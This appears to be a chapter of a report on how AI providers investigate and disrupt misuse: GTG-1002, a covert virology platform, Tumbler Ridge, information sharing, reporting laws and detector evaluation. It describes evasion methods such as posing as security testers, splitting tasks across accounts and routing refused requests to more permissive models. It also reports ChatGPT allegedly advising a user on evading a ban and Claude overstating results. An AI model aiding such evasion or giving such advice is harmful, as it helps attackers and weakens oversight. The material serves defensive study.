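Strong conclusions about a detector are expensive because they require many red-team campaigns. Catching ten out of ten doesn't show that a detector is excellent, since one that misses a quarter of campaigns would do the same about 6% of the time (0.75^10). Even catching 30 out of 30 would be weak evidence against a miss rate of 10%, because a detector with that miss rate would do so about 4% of the time.

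## Investigating an alert and cutting off the operator

At Anthropic, a threat intelligence team follows up on alerts by investigating who is misusing Claude, how, and with what other tools. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the team's steps as detecting, investigating, attributing and disrupting misuse, strengthening the safeguards, and sharing the findings. In practice the steps overlap, and investigators may ban one account while still looking for the next.

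### From an alert to a case

Some leads come from outside the provider. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences. Anthropic found many of their accounts through public reporting and more through private exchanges with partners.

Triage comes first because there are more alerts than investigators. The most urgent question is whether someone is being harmed now. An intrusion in progress needs immediate attention, while a request that a classifier has already blocked can usually wait. Risk scores help order the remaining alerts, which are becoming more serious. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned cyber actors with a medium or higher score rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of their study year, though better detection may explain part of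 that rise.

A person then reads the exchanges to work out what the user was trying to do and whether it worked. Success is hard to judge because a model's claims to have succeeded can be false. In the espionage campaign described below, Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. An investigator who believed every claim would overcount the victims. Investigators also use models, and Anthropic's team relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from that campaign.

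The provider then searches for the operator's other accounts. In its weapons cases, Anthropic calls an operation "disrupted" when it has banned every account it could link to the operator. A "disrupted" operation may therefore still be partly running, through accounts that Anthropic did not link.

A provider can cut off an operator without attribution (working out who is behind the activity). Anthropic banned a user in China who was drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon, although it could not tie the work to a specific organisation. Knowing who the operator is still helps a provider decide whom to warn and estimate how hard the operator will try to return.

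Attribution is also getting harder, because models now supply much of the skill that used to suggest a state or a large criminal group. Two undergraduates at a Chinese university took part in one espionage operation against roughly 50 organisations, and one of them was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company.

### Ban now or keep watching

An early ban can warn the operator before investigators have found the other accounts. Suppose an operator runs 20 accounts, each making one break-in attempt a day, and investigators know of five. They can ban those five now, or wait four days and ban the 18 they will have found by then. In either case the operator replaces the lost accounts after three days. If the early ban leads investigators to no further accounts, the first week looks like this:

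| | Ban 5 accounts now | Wait, then ban 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on days 1 to 4 | 65 | 80 |
| Attempts on days 5 to 7 | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 125 | 86 |

Waiting prevents 39 attempts over the week but allows 15 more in the first four days. That is worthwhile if the attempts are spam. But if each one could expose a hospital's records, the provider would be knowingly leaving victims unprotected in order to protect later ones. The provider also might not find the other 13 accounts, while the 15 extra attempts are nearly certain.

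A provider also has options between the two. Besides blocking dangerous exchanges, it can warn the targets so they can fix the vulnerability while the investigation continues. The warning may alert the operator, though less clearly than a ban would. The provider can also ban accounts one by one as it finds them, as Anthropic did in its best-documented case.

### The GTG-1002 timeline

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for a group that it believes, with high confidence, worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the main source for this account. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, added details under oath at a congressional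 hearing, which the House Committee on Homeland Security published as *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Up to two weeks before detection | First attack activity that Anthropic could confirm |
| Mid-September 2025 | A detection system raises an alarm and a human investigation starts at once |
| The next ten days | Anthropic bans accounts as it finds them, notifies affected organisations and works with authorities |
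| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 17 December 2025 | Graham testifies |

Up to 24 days therefore passed between the first confirmed attack and the end of the ten-day response, a long time given how fast the group worked. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, write code to exploit it and get into the network, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes checking the results. Ten nine-hour working days would leave time for about 20 such sequences in a row, and the group attacked several targets at once.

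The operators delayed detection by telling Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the work among many accounts, so each task looked legitimate. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. A group that worked more slowly might have gone undetected for longer.

The bans could not undo the successful intrusions. Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams its access to victims' networks, and those teams would not have needed Claude to use that access. Only the victims could remove those intruders, so notifying the victims may have mattered as much as the bans.

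### What outside experts doubted

Several security specialists thought the report contained too little evidence. It had no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of attacking computers, that let an organisation check whether the same group has attacked it. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that defenders therefore could not tell whether they were victims too. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could already detect them.

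Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with firms and laboratories that have agreements with it. That helped those partners but not small companies without such an agreement. By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing domain names and network addresses for several of its cases, which partly answers the criticism for later investigations.

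Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had to step in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the system around Claude, and that this was the hardest part. Anthropic's estimate covers the running of the attacks, so it understates the skill the group needed to start them.

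Anthropic also misreported the request rate in its public summary, first giving it as thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a human typist. Outsiders could not have found the mistake because only Anthropic has the logs.

The attribution to China rests partly on behavior that anyone could imitate. The operators kept to office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic also cites stronger evidence, namely the choice of targets and overlaps with the infrastructure of known Chinese groups, but it has not published all of its evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would choose a closely watched American model over a private one, and suggested that they may have wanted to be noticed. The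 decision to ban the operators doesn't depend on the attribution, because breaking into companies violates Anthropic's rules whoever does it.

### The platform that came back

In May 2026, a grant application led Anthropic to a covert platform for life scientists. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, so investigators using a triage rule based only on harm done would have closed the case.

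Many of the platform's users were virologists with links to civilian and military institutions. The platform used US infrastructure to hide their locations and a zero-data-retention service to hide their exchanges. But its developers built it using Claude accounts outside the zero-retention service, and in those exchanges they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals. This probably explains how Anthropic learned so much about the platform.

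When the investigation ended in May, Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. In September, Anthropic was still banning accounts as it detected them.

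Investigators learned from the returned accounts how the operator was redirecting biology questions to other companies' models, and that the research had probably gone beyond a funding proposal. But in the meantime, Claude wrote much of the redirecting code and edited some of the scientists' research documents. Anthropic does not say whether it left any of these accounts open so it could watch them.

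Banning the operator could not solve the problem while the scientists had another way to access the model. Anthropic could have cut off the zero-retention partners, but that would also have cut off their honest customers. A partner willing to check its own users could remove the platform with much less disruption to honest customers.

### Attacks that take hours, investigations that take days

| Event | Time |
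|---|---|
| A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate goes from one stolen developer token to full control of a cloud environment | About 3 hours |
| An affiliate copies login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations | About 34 hours |
| A Russian-speaking criminal attacks roughly 30 AI companies | About 4 days |
| Anthropic notices GTG-1002 | Up to 2 weeks |
| Anthropic investigates GTG-1002 and bans its accounts | 10 days |
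| Attackers use one stolen AI key against further victims | About 3 weeks |

The response times come from one case, and Anthropic may have become faster since. Even so, only an automatic measure can reliably interrupt a three-hour takeover.

Automatic blocking works best when a single request is enough to show the harm, such as a request to write ransomware. But many steps in a cloud takeover look like authorised security testing.

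A provider could instead have the system freeze a suspicious account until someone reviews it, much as Greenblatt suggested. At the 14% precision of the earlier two-stage example, about six out of seven frozen accounts would belong to innocent customers. A student could tolerate an hour's wait, but a hospital whose software depends on the account might not. The provider would therefore need much better evidence or a very fast review before freezing a large customer's account.

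Human investigators are better suited to slower misuse that no single request reveals, such as the virology platform or the Moscow buyer who had Claude write requests for price quotes. They are also needed for any action outside the model, such as telling a company that someone has stolen its key or asking a hosting firm to shut down a relay.

Anthropic's investigators could cancel the stolen key. The thieves used it to compromise a French retail chain and probe an identity platform. Anthropic does not report when it first noticed the misuse. If it had noticed after two weeks and cancelled the key immediately, it would have prevented the last week of attacks.

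### Turning a case into a detector

A provider can use what it learns from a banned operator to recognise later attempts. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic banned a criminal who had used Claude to steal data and demand payment, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, and then began developing a classifier for that kind of activity. After GTG-1002, it improved its cyber classifiers and started work on early detection of autonomous attacks. It has since launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

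These improvements did not prevent similar campaigns from starting. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of actor it investigated, helped by free software that reproduces much of the group's system. The operation that included the two students was one example. The new detectors may have caught it sooner than the old ones would have, but Anthropic does not say how long detection took.

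Investigators can also watch for particular people. When Anthropic banned the Moscow buyer, it added monitoring for attempts to open new accounts. This takes less work than building a new classifier and is less likely to affect innocent users, but it only works while the operator keeps some recognisable habit.

### When to tell the police

A banned user can continue elsewhere, so a provider sometimes has to decide whether to notify law enforcement. OpenAI faced this choice with the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting of 10 February 2026. It banned the suspect's account about eight months before the shooting but did not notify law enforcement.

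The main news reports agree on that sequence, but the reasons for it remain in dispute. *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) reports that new court filings describe internal warnings at OpenAI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police, according to *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. If the complaint is right, the detector and the people who read its alarms did their jobs, and the failure was OpenAI's decision not to refer the account.

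The ban also appears not to have lasted. ChatGPT reportedly gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban, which implies that the shooter had returned to the service (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026). *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot's advice as "Just be clever about it." An amended lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT also helped with 3D-printing a high-capacity magazine and generated elaborate shooting scenarios (CBS News, *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

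What OpenAI has changed since is also contested. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly. British Columbia is suing the company in California, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's claim that OpenAI never delivered promised safety reforms. In September the Canadian government said Follman's findings raised "serious questions" about the company, as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. OpenAI says it reviews a user's behaviour over time, which should give its staff better evidence but does not settle how much evidence justifies calling the police.

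### Reporting too little and too much

"Imminent" is a demanding test. Eight months before an attack there may be no date, target or weapon, so OpenAI's reviewers could have applied the rule correctly and still missed the suspect. The test suits biological weapons even less, because one could take months to make and the best chance to stop its use would have passed by the time that use was imminent.

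A provider also sees only part of the evidence. Police may already know about a person's threats, guns or earlier crises, and a worrying conversation could matter a great deal alongside those records. If the provider waits until its own evidence is conclusive, the police can't combine the two.

Lowering the threshold has a price, though. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the owners would go on to attack someone. Three possible rules might work out as follows, with invented numbers:

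| Accounts the provider refers | Referrals | Future attackers among them | Referrals per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a target, a method and a date | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| Those with serious signs of intent | 500 | 4 | 125 |
| All banned accounts | 10,000 | 5 | 2,000 |

The second rule finds two more attackers than the first but produces 450 more referrals. Many people would accept that if a referral meant a discreet check of police records, but they might not if it meant sending armed officers to the home of a teenager who writes horror stories. Referring everyone adds 9,500 people to find one more attacker, and could make the urgent cases harder to pick out.

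Over-reporting can also drive away people who need help. Someone with violent thoughts may tell a chatbot what they would tell nobody else, and may stop if they expect the police to read it. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes this as a conflict between reporting threats and protecting users' confidentiality. A threshold between the first two rules seems more defensible than either extreme, with a specialist in violence or mental health reviewing doubtful cases and the provider recording who overruled a recommendation and why.

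Local police are the wrong people to report to in some of the most serious cases. When a government supports the suspicious research, its police are unlikely to investigate, and in some countries a report could endanger someone who has done nothing wrong. Anthropic reported the virology platform to government authorities but left the scientists' names out of its public account because naming them could put them at risk.

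## Warning other companies and governments

An operator banned by one provider can sign up with another, which will not know about the earlier investigation unless someone warns it. Many operators use several services from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity is "seldom limited to one platform" and that some operators use different companies' models at different stages of their work.

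### Each company sees a fragment

The Russian espionage group that stole 300,000 identity records also broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels. It redirected guests' traffic to its own servers and tried to install malware on their devices. Microsoft's threat researchers described this method from the victims' side in July 2026. Two months later, Anthropic described how the same group had used Claude to build and run its tools, but neither company's account covered the whole operation.

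*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can combine models to do harm even when each model is safe on its own. In September 2026, Anthropic published two real cases of people spreading their work over several companies' models.

One case was the covert platform for life scientists, which sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. The competitor would have seen a biology question from a customer, with no sign that the customer had chosen the model for its weaker safeguards. Perhaps neither company would have noticed if the developer had not used Claude to write the routing code.

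The other case involved Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer that was collecting solutions to hacking exercises before releasing a new model. Its staff first tried Claude Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. The other company's model solved the exercises, while Opus 4.6 mostly graded the answers. Each company therefore saw only part of the work, either solving security exercises, which many students do, or grading the answers.

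In both cases, Anthropic's stricter safeguards moved the work to a more permissive model. The safeguards still help if that model is much weaker than Claude. If it is nearly as capable, the public is only about as safe as the most permissive provider makes it, and warning that provider may achieve more than improving Claude's classifiers again.

A provider may never learn what happened after a refusal, because few operators are likely to reveal it. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI did find out. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

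### What is worth sharing

| What a company shares | What the recipient can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account and network indicators, such as email addresses and servers | Search for the same operator immediately | The operator can replace them quickly, and innocent people may use the same server |
| Attack patterns, such as how an operator divides up work | Build a detector that also works on new operators | Some legitimate customers behave the same way |
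| Training examples for classifiers | Retrain a classifier to recognise a new jailbreak | The examples may contain dangerous content or customers' private text |
| Test results | Check its own model for the same weakness | A leak would show attackers where to look |

Indicators are the fastest to use but need checking. Suppose a provider sends a competitor 40 network addresses that an operator has used. The competitor finds that 39 of them lead to the same 12 accounts, all opened in one week. The last belongs to a commercial VPN, a service that hides its users' locations, and 5,000 of the competitor's customers use it. Banning every match would remove the 12 likely suspect accounts and thousands of innocent customers. The competitor has to treat the addresses as leads and look for a second sign before it acts.

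Patterns of behavior stay useful for longer than server addresses, because an operator can rent a new server more easily than invent a new way of working. They also help a provider that the operator has never used. Test results are most useful when companies measure severity in the same way, and one purpose of Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale is to help them do so.

A company can also give each recipient only the findings it can use. When Anthropic investigated the studio behind the fake dating personas, it published the studio's domain names and server addresses. It told Apple and Google privately how the apps had evaded their app store review processes. It also sent relevant details to the companies whose models the studio had used to write short replies and edit images.

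### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main formal channel between competitors is a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, which every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what they may exchange:

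- vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks
- threats, such as suspected attackers and the technical traces they leave
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyber attacks

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving detectors, testing models and preparing for incidents. A company that admits a weakness to competitors therefore has some assurance that they will not use the information to improve their products.

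The Forum defines the second category, threats, as attempts to get into a model without authorisation or to manipulate it. That covers someone who uses a stolen key or a jailbreak. It less clearly covers a customer with a legitimate account who asks innocent-looking questions to help them build a weapon, although a provider might most want to warn others about this person.

Only some of what the members have done with the agreement is public. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation that grades AI companies on safety, said the details of its use were unclear. The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used the agreement to develop test data for dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity.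 In May the Forum credited the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements" but did not describe any.

Neither document gives the number of warnings, how quickly they arrived, or an example of an operation that a warning helped stop. The agreement clearly works for sharing information about weaknesses, but there is much less public evidence that it works for warning about operations in progress.

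The closest thing to such evidence concerns distillation. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began pooling their detection methods through the Forum, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a commentary that cites Bloomberg. All three companies lose money when someone copies their models, so they had a commercial reason to cooperate. That reason would be weaker if the threat were a paying customer whose biology work looked suspicious.

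The agreement also leaves out companies whose models an operator might turn to next. xAI is not a participant, and the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that it systematically shares such information with the industry. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Including Chinese developers would close a larger gap, but Zhipu's own staff were bypassing the safeguards, and membership would show them how the companies they target detect this.

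Companies can still warn each other outside the Forum, as Anthropic did about the virology platform. Anthropic also shared intelligence with governments about an Iran-linked user who was compiling guides to the positions of US naval forces. Companies decide case by case whether to share such warnings. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to include governments, and a month later its director, Meserole (2026), told the US Congress that the channel was private. Governments also warn companies, as three US agencies did in September when they described the Chinese extraction campaigns.

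### What three public reports let a defender do

A public report reaches small companies that have no agreement with anyone. The latest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google help different readers.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers seven kinds of harm, from cyber attacks to biological misuse. For several cases it lists domain names, network addresses or the names of malicious apps, which security teams can search for in their own records the same day. Other AI providers also learn how the accounts involved behaved, including the use of resellers and the routing of refused requests.

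In the biological cases, however, Anthropic left out the identifying details, so another provider can learn the pattern but can't look for the people involved. Even so, Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its service to develop biological weapons.

OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, concerns propaganda, not catastrophic misuse. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the report describes a Russian-controlled research organisation in Latin America and an Iranian operation with seven fake journalists. Editors who have quoted the research organisation can now check those stories. But OpenAI did not identify the dozen or so outlets that ran the Iranian operation's articles, so their readers have less information for checking what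 they read.

The Russian operators had used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. These updates exposed campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). An outside researcher who sees only the published propaganda would not have this evidence. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI also gave the authorities information on the Russian and Iranian operations.

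Google has a wider view of cyber attacks and can describe ones that did not involve its models. Its November report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's Gemini. The May edition of the same series drew on cases from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins for the victims.

The November report describes Russian-speaking hackers who used a system called exploit_agent to run what Google considers the first fully automated cyber attack. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. Network defenders can look for these traces whichever model the attackers used. Mancini (2026) reports in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* that attackers also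 have software that analyzes each new security update, identifies the flaw it fixes and builds an attack. Defenders therefore need to install updates faster.

Public reports are slow, however. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, and the server address it lists for the dating-app studio dates from April, five months before publication. The operator could have abandoned the server long before the report came out. Old addresses still help a company find out whether it was a victim, but a provider trying to catch the operator needs a private warning within hours or days.

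### Why companies hold back

Privacy law is one constraint on what companies can share. Under EU law an email or network address can be personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to give it to a competitor. The US Stored Communications Act limits when certain providers may volunteer the contents of customers' communications, though it makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. It is less clear how far the law applies to chatbot conversations, and a biological project that is months from completion may not qualify as an emergency.

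Companies can expose less data by running customers' email and network addresses through the same one-way function and sharing only the resulting codes. A match then shows that two companies share a customer without revealing the rest of either list. This protects long, unusual email addresses fairly well. It does little for IPv4 addresses, the older and still common type of network address, because only about 4.3 billion are possible and a computer can calculate the code for every one. The method also finds only exact matches, so an operator who uses a new email address with each provider would escape it.

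Competition law creates a different risk, because an agreement among large rivals to refuse a customer can look like a boycott. The Forum has therefore built antitrust safeguards into its agreement. Companies can lower the risk by sharing the evidence and letting each one decide what to do, although one of them may then keep the customer.

Commercial secrecy can also discourage warnings, since a company that reports a jailbreak reveals a weakness in its product to competitors. The Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear lawsuits, penalties or a loss of competitive position. It wants clearer legal protection and wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting, so that a company doesn't create a legal duty by warning a rival.

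The separation makes sense for near misses and uncertain signals. It is harder to defend for a confirmed plot, because six competitors could know about a serious danger while the government did not. The Forum also represents the companies that would have to report, and they benefit from narrow reporting duties.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent for legal protection. It shielded companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they exchanged technical signs of cyber attacks, provided they removed personal details they knew to be irrelevant. A similar law could cover signs of biological misuse. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed the 2015 act because they feared it would send personal data to intelligence agencies with too little oversight. Their objection would be stronger here because a chatbot conversation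 can contain someone's medical worries or political views, while a typical cyber indicator is a server address or a piece of malware.

Attackers can also learn from published details. GTG-1002's methods spread widely after Anthropic described them. Publication may have contributed, but the free software that reproduces them is enough to explain the spread. Publishing a domain name does smaller but more certain harm, because the operator then knows to stop using it. A company can avoid much of this harm by sharing the sensitive details privately with those who can act on them, as Anthropic did with Apple and Google, but this leaves out everyone the company doesn't think to tell.

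### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 has required reports since January 2026. The EU's AI Act has required them since August 2025 from providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and its voluntary code of practice adds fixed deadlines for companies that sign it.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
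| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Misuse that counts | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An incident that leads to death, serious harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| First report | 15 days after discovery | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
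| Urgent cases | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Covered by the shorter deadlines |
| Later reports | No fixed schedule | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| Attempts that cause no harm | Generally not covered | Generally not covered |

SB 53 also covers certain thefts of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), losses of control that injure someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The EU definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of fundamental rights. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code, companies must also describe the root cause of an incident and the model's involvement in it, and keep the records for at least five years.

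California's 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, so it is not a general duty to warn about planned attacks. Neither a blocked request for help with a weapon nor the application for funding to make a virus more transmissible would count. The Tumbler Ridge shooting was below California's threshold for a catastrophe, and GTG-1002's break-ins probably were too, though similar attacks in Europe might be reportable under the five-day rule.

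These laws therefore help governments learn from disasters more than prevent them. The most useful warnings come earlier and are still voluntary. Legislators could extend the duty to serious attempts, but a broad definition would produce many false alarms, and the Forum warns that too many reports can hide the important ones. It adds that an authority needs people who can act on the reports. A duty to report only attempts at mass killing that human investigators have confirmed would avoid most of the false alarms.

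China's 2023 rules for generative AI already require providers to report users' misuse to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute, although the rules focus on unlawful content rather than catastrophes. They also show the danger of a broad reporting duty, since "misuse" can include political speech in a country that punishes dissent.

### Models that anyone can download

No warning system covers someone who runs a model on their own computers. The developer of a downloadable model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users can retrain it to comply, and nobody else reads their exchanges with it. A company that hosts the model for others could screen its users like any other provider, but they can switch to another host or run the model themselves.

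Several operators in the public reports were already using local models. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished platform uses local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. A military researcher in China connected targeting software built with Claude to a model on an internal network. The Chinese campaigns that OpenAI described in February 2026 also used local models.

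Sceptics conclude that monitoring hosted models catches mainly careless people, while everyone else loses some privacy. The operators' behaviour is evidence against the strongest version of this view. Zhipu develops its own models but still went to considerable trouble to use American ones. The virologists could have downloaded a free model but used a covert platform to reach Claude, evidently because they wanted something the free models didn't offer. These cases don't show how common such people are, because anyone satisfied with a local model never appears in Anthropic's records.

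Much of the disagreement depends on how far downloadable models lag behind hosted ones. If hosted models gain a dangerous ability in January and downloadable ones match it in October, then for nine months anyone who needs that ability has to use a service that can monitor them. After that, monitoring affects only people who lack the skill or equipment to switch, or who don't bother. The best hosted models may have gained further abilities by then that are still worth monitoring, but the earlier ability will be permanently available without monitoring. Illicit distillation can shorten the delay.

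The same nine months help defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology. Defenders with trusted access can use a new hosted model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model of their own. They can't update everyone's immune system in a comparable way, and developing and distributing a vaccine against an unknown threat could take much longer. In biology, delay helps mainly if governments use it to improve disease surveillance, stockpiles and controls on laboratory materials.

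A hosted service can also let investigators learn about users before they leave. Banning the Yemeni weapons group could not remove its offline toolkit, but by then Anthropic knew about the group's weapons programmes and could tell governments about them. A government can look for a rocket workshop or block a shipment of parts, whichever model the engineers use next.

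## Judging whether the detection works

A provider cannot count the misuse it never noticed, so its recall in real use is unknown. The number of bans is not a substitute. Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a service one year and the provider bans half of them. The next year, 2,000 accounts misuse it and the provider bans a quarter. It reports 500 bans both times, although the number of accounts it missed has tripled from 500 to 1,500. A fall in bans is just as ambiguous, because attackers may have left or learned to avoid notice.

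Reading a random sample of unflagged traffic helps very little in judging whether detection works. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and find no misuse, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is malicious. A service with 100 million exchanges a day could still be missing almost 100,000 malicious ones daily.

Comparing two detectors can give a rough estimate of how many misusers both miss. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If one detector finds 100 misusers, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the same method gives a total of 100 × 80 / 40 = 200 misusers, of whom the two detectors together found 140, or 70%. But this assumes that the detectors miss people independently. If the same trick hides misusers from both, the true total is higher and the estimate of recall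 is too high.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

A rise in risk scores can be hard to interpret. For example, Guru and colleagues found that the share of Anthropic's 832 banned cyber accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second.

One explanation is that the attackers became more dangerous. In the second half, Guru and colleagues saw 8.9% more cases of actors using Claude to list the user accounts on a victim's systems, and 6.2% more automated data theft. Development of attack tools fell by 12%. This fits a move from preparation to live attacks, but the changes are small compared with a jump of 23 percentage points, and the median number of techniques per actor stayed the same. If many accounts score just below the cut-off for "medium", a slight overall rise in scores can push many of them over it. The average score in each half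 would show whether this happened.

Better detection could produce the same rise even if the attackers did not change. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk actors use the service in each half. In the first half, the provider catches 20% of both groups, so 100 of its 300 bans (33%) are of higher-risk actors. In the second half, it gets better at detecting serious attacks and catches 50% of the higher-risk group but still 20% of the low-risk group, so 250 of its 450 bans (56%) are of higher-risk actors. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic's classifiers also feed into the risk score, so changing them could affect both which accounts Anthropic bans and how it rates them.

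The choice of accounts is a third possible cause, because the study covers only bans with enough detail on record. If investigators kept fuller records of serious cases in the second half, the study would have included more of those cases.

Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations using data that only it holds. It could run the old detectors alongside the new ones for a few months to see which bans came from the upgrade. It could also publish the total number of bans in each half, and how many accounts it left out for lack of detail, to show whether the selection changed. Analysts could score a random sample of all bans without knowing the dates. Records from companies that investigate break-ins for victims would be a useful outside check because they do not depend on Anthropic's detectors.

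### Measures and how they mislead

| Measure | What it helps to judge | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on planted test cases | Whether the detectors catch known kinds of misuse | The testers plant only the kinds they have thought of |
| False positives on real traffic | How often the system disturbs innocent users | Reviewers may be wrong about who is innocent, and an average can hide a high rate among biologists or security testers |
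| Time from first misuse to ban | How long the operator had to work | It covers only operators the provider caught, and the real start may be earlier than the first misuse it found |
| Exchanges served before the ban | How much help the operator got | One excellent answer may matter more than 1,000 poor ones, and unlinked accounts are missing from the count |
| Time until the operator returns | Whether bans last | A long gap may mean that the operator gave up, moved to a competitor or came back unnoticed |

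The average time to a ban can rise when detection improves. Suppose a provider bans eight operators after two days each and misses two others, so its average is two days. A new monitor then catches the other two after 60 days, and the average rises to 13.6 days. A reviewer should therefore ask for the time taken in every case, not just the average.

Planted campaigns avoid much of this uncertainty, because the team running them knows when the misuse began, which accounts it used and how much the model helped. A provider can get only a few results this way, but they are better evidence about recall than any number of bans.

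### From red-team results to an estimate of risk

None of these measures shows how much detection is enough. Developers can try to answer that with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds. If a model is too weak to help with a weapon, the developer can argue that it is safe for that reason. Once the model has the dangerous ability, the developer has to show that safeguards keep the risk tolerable.

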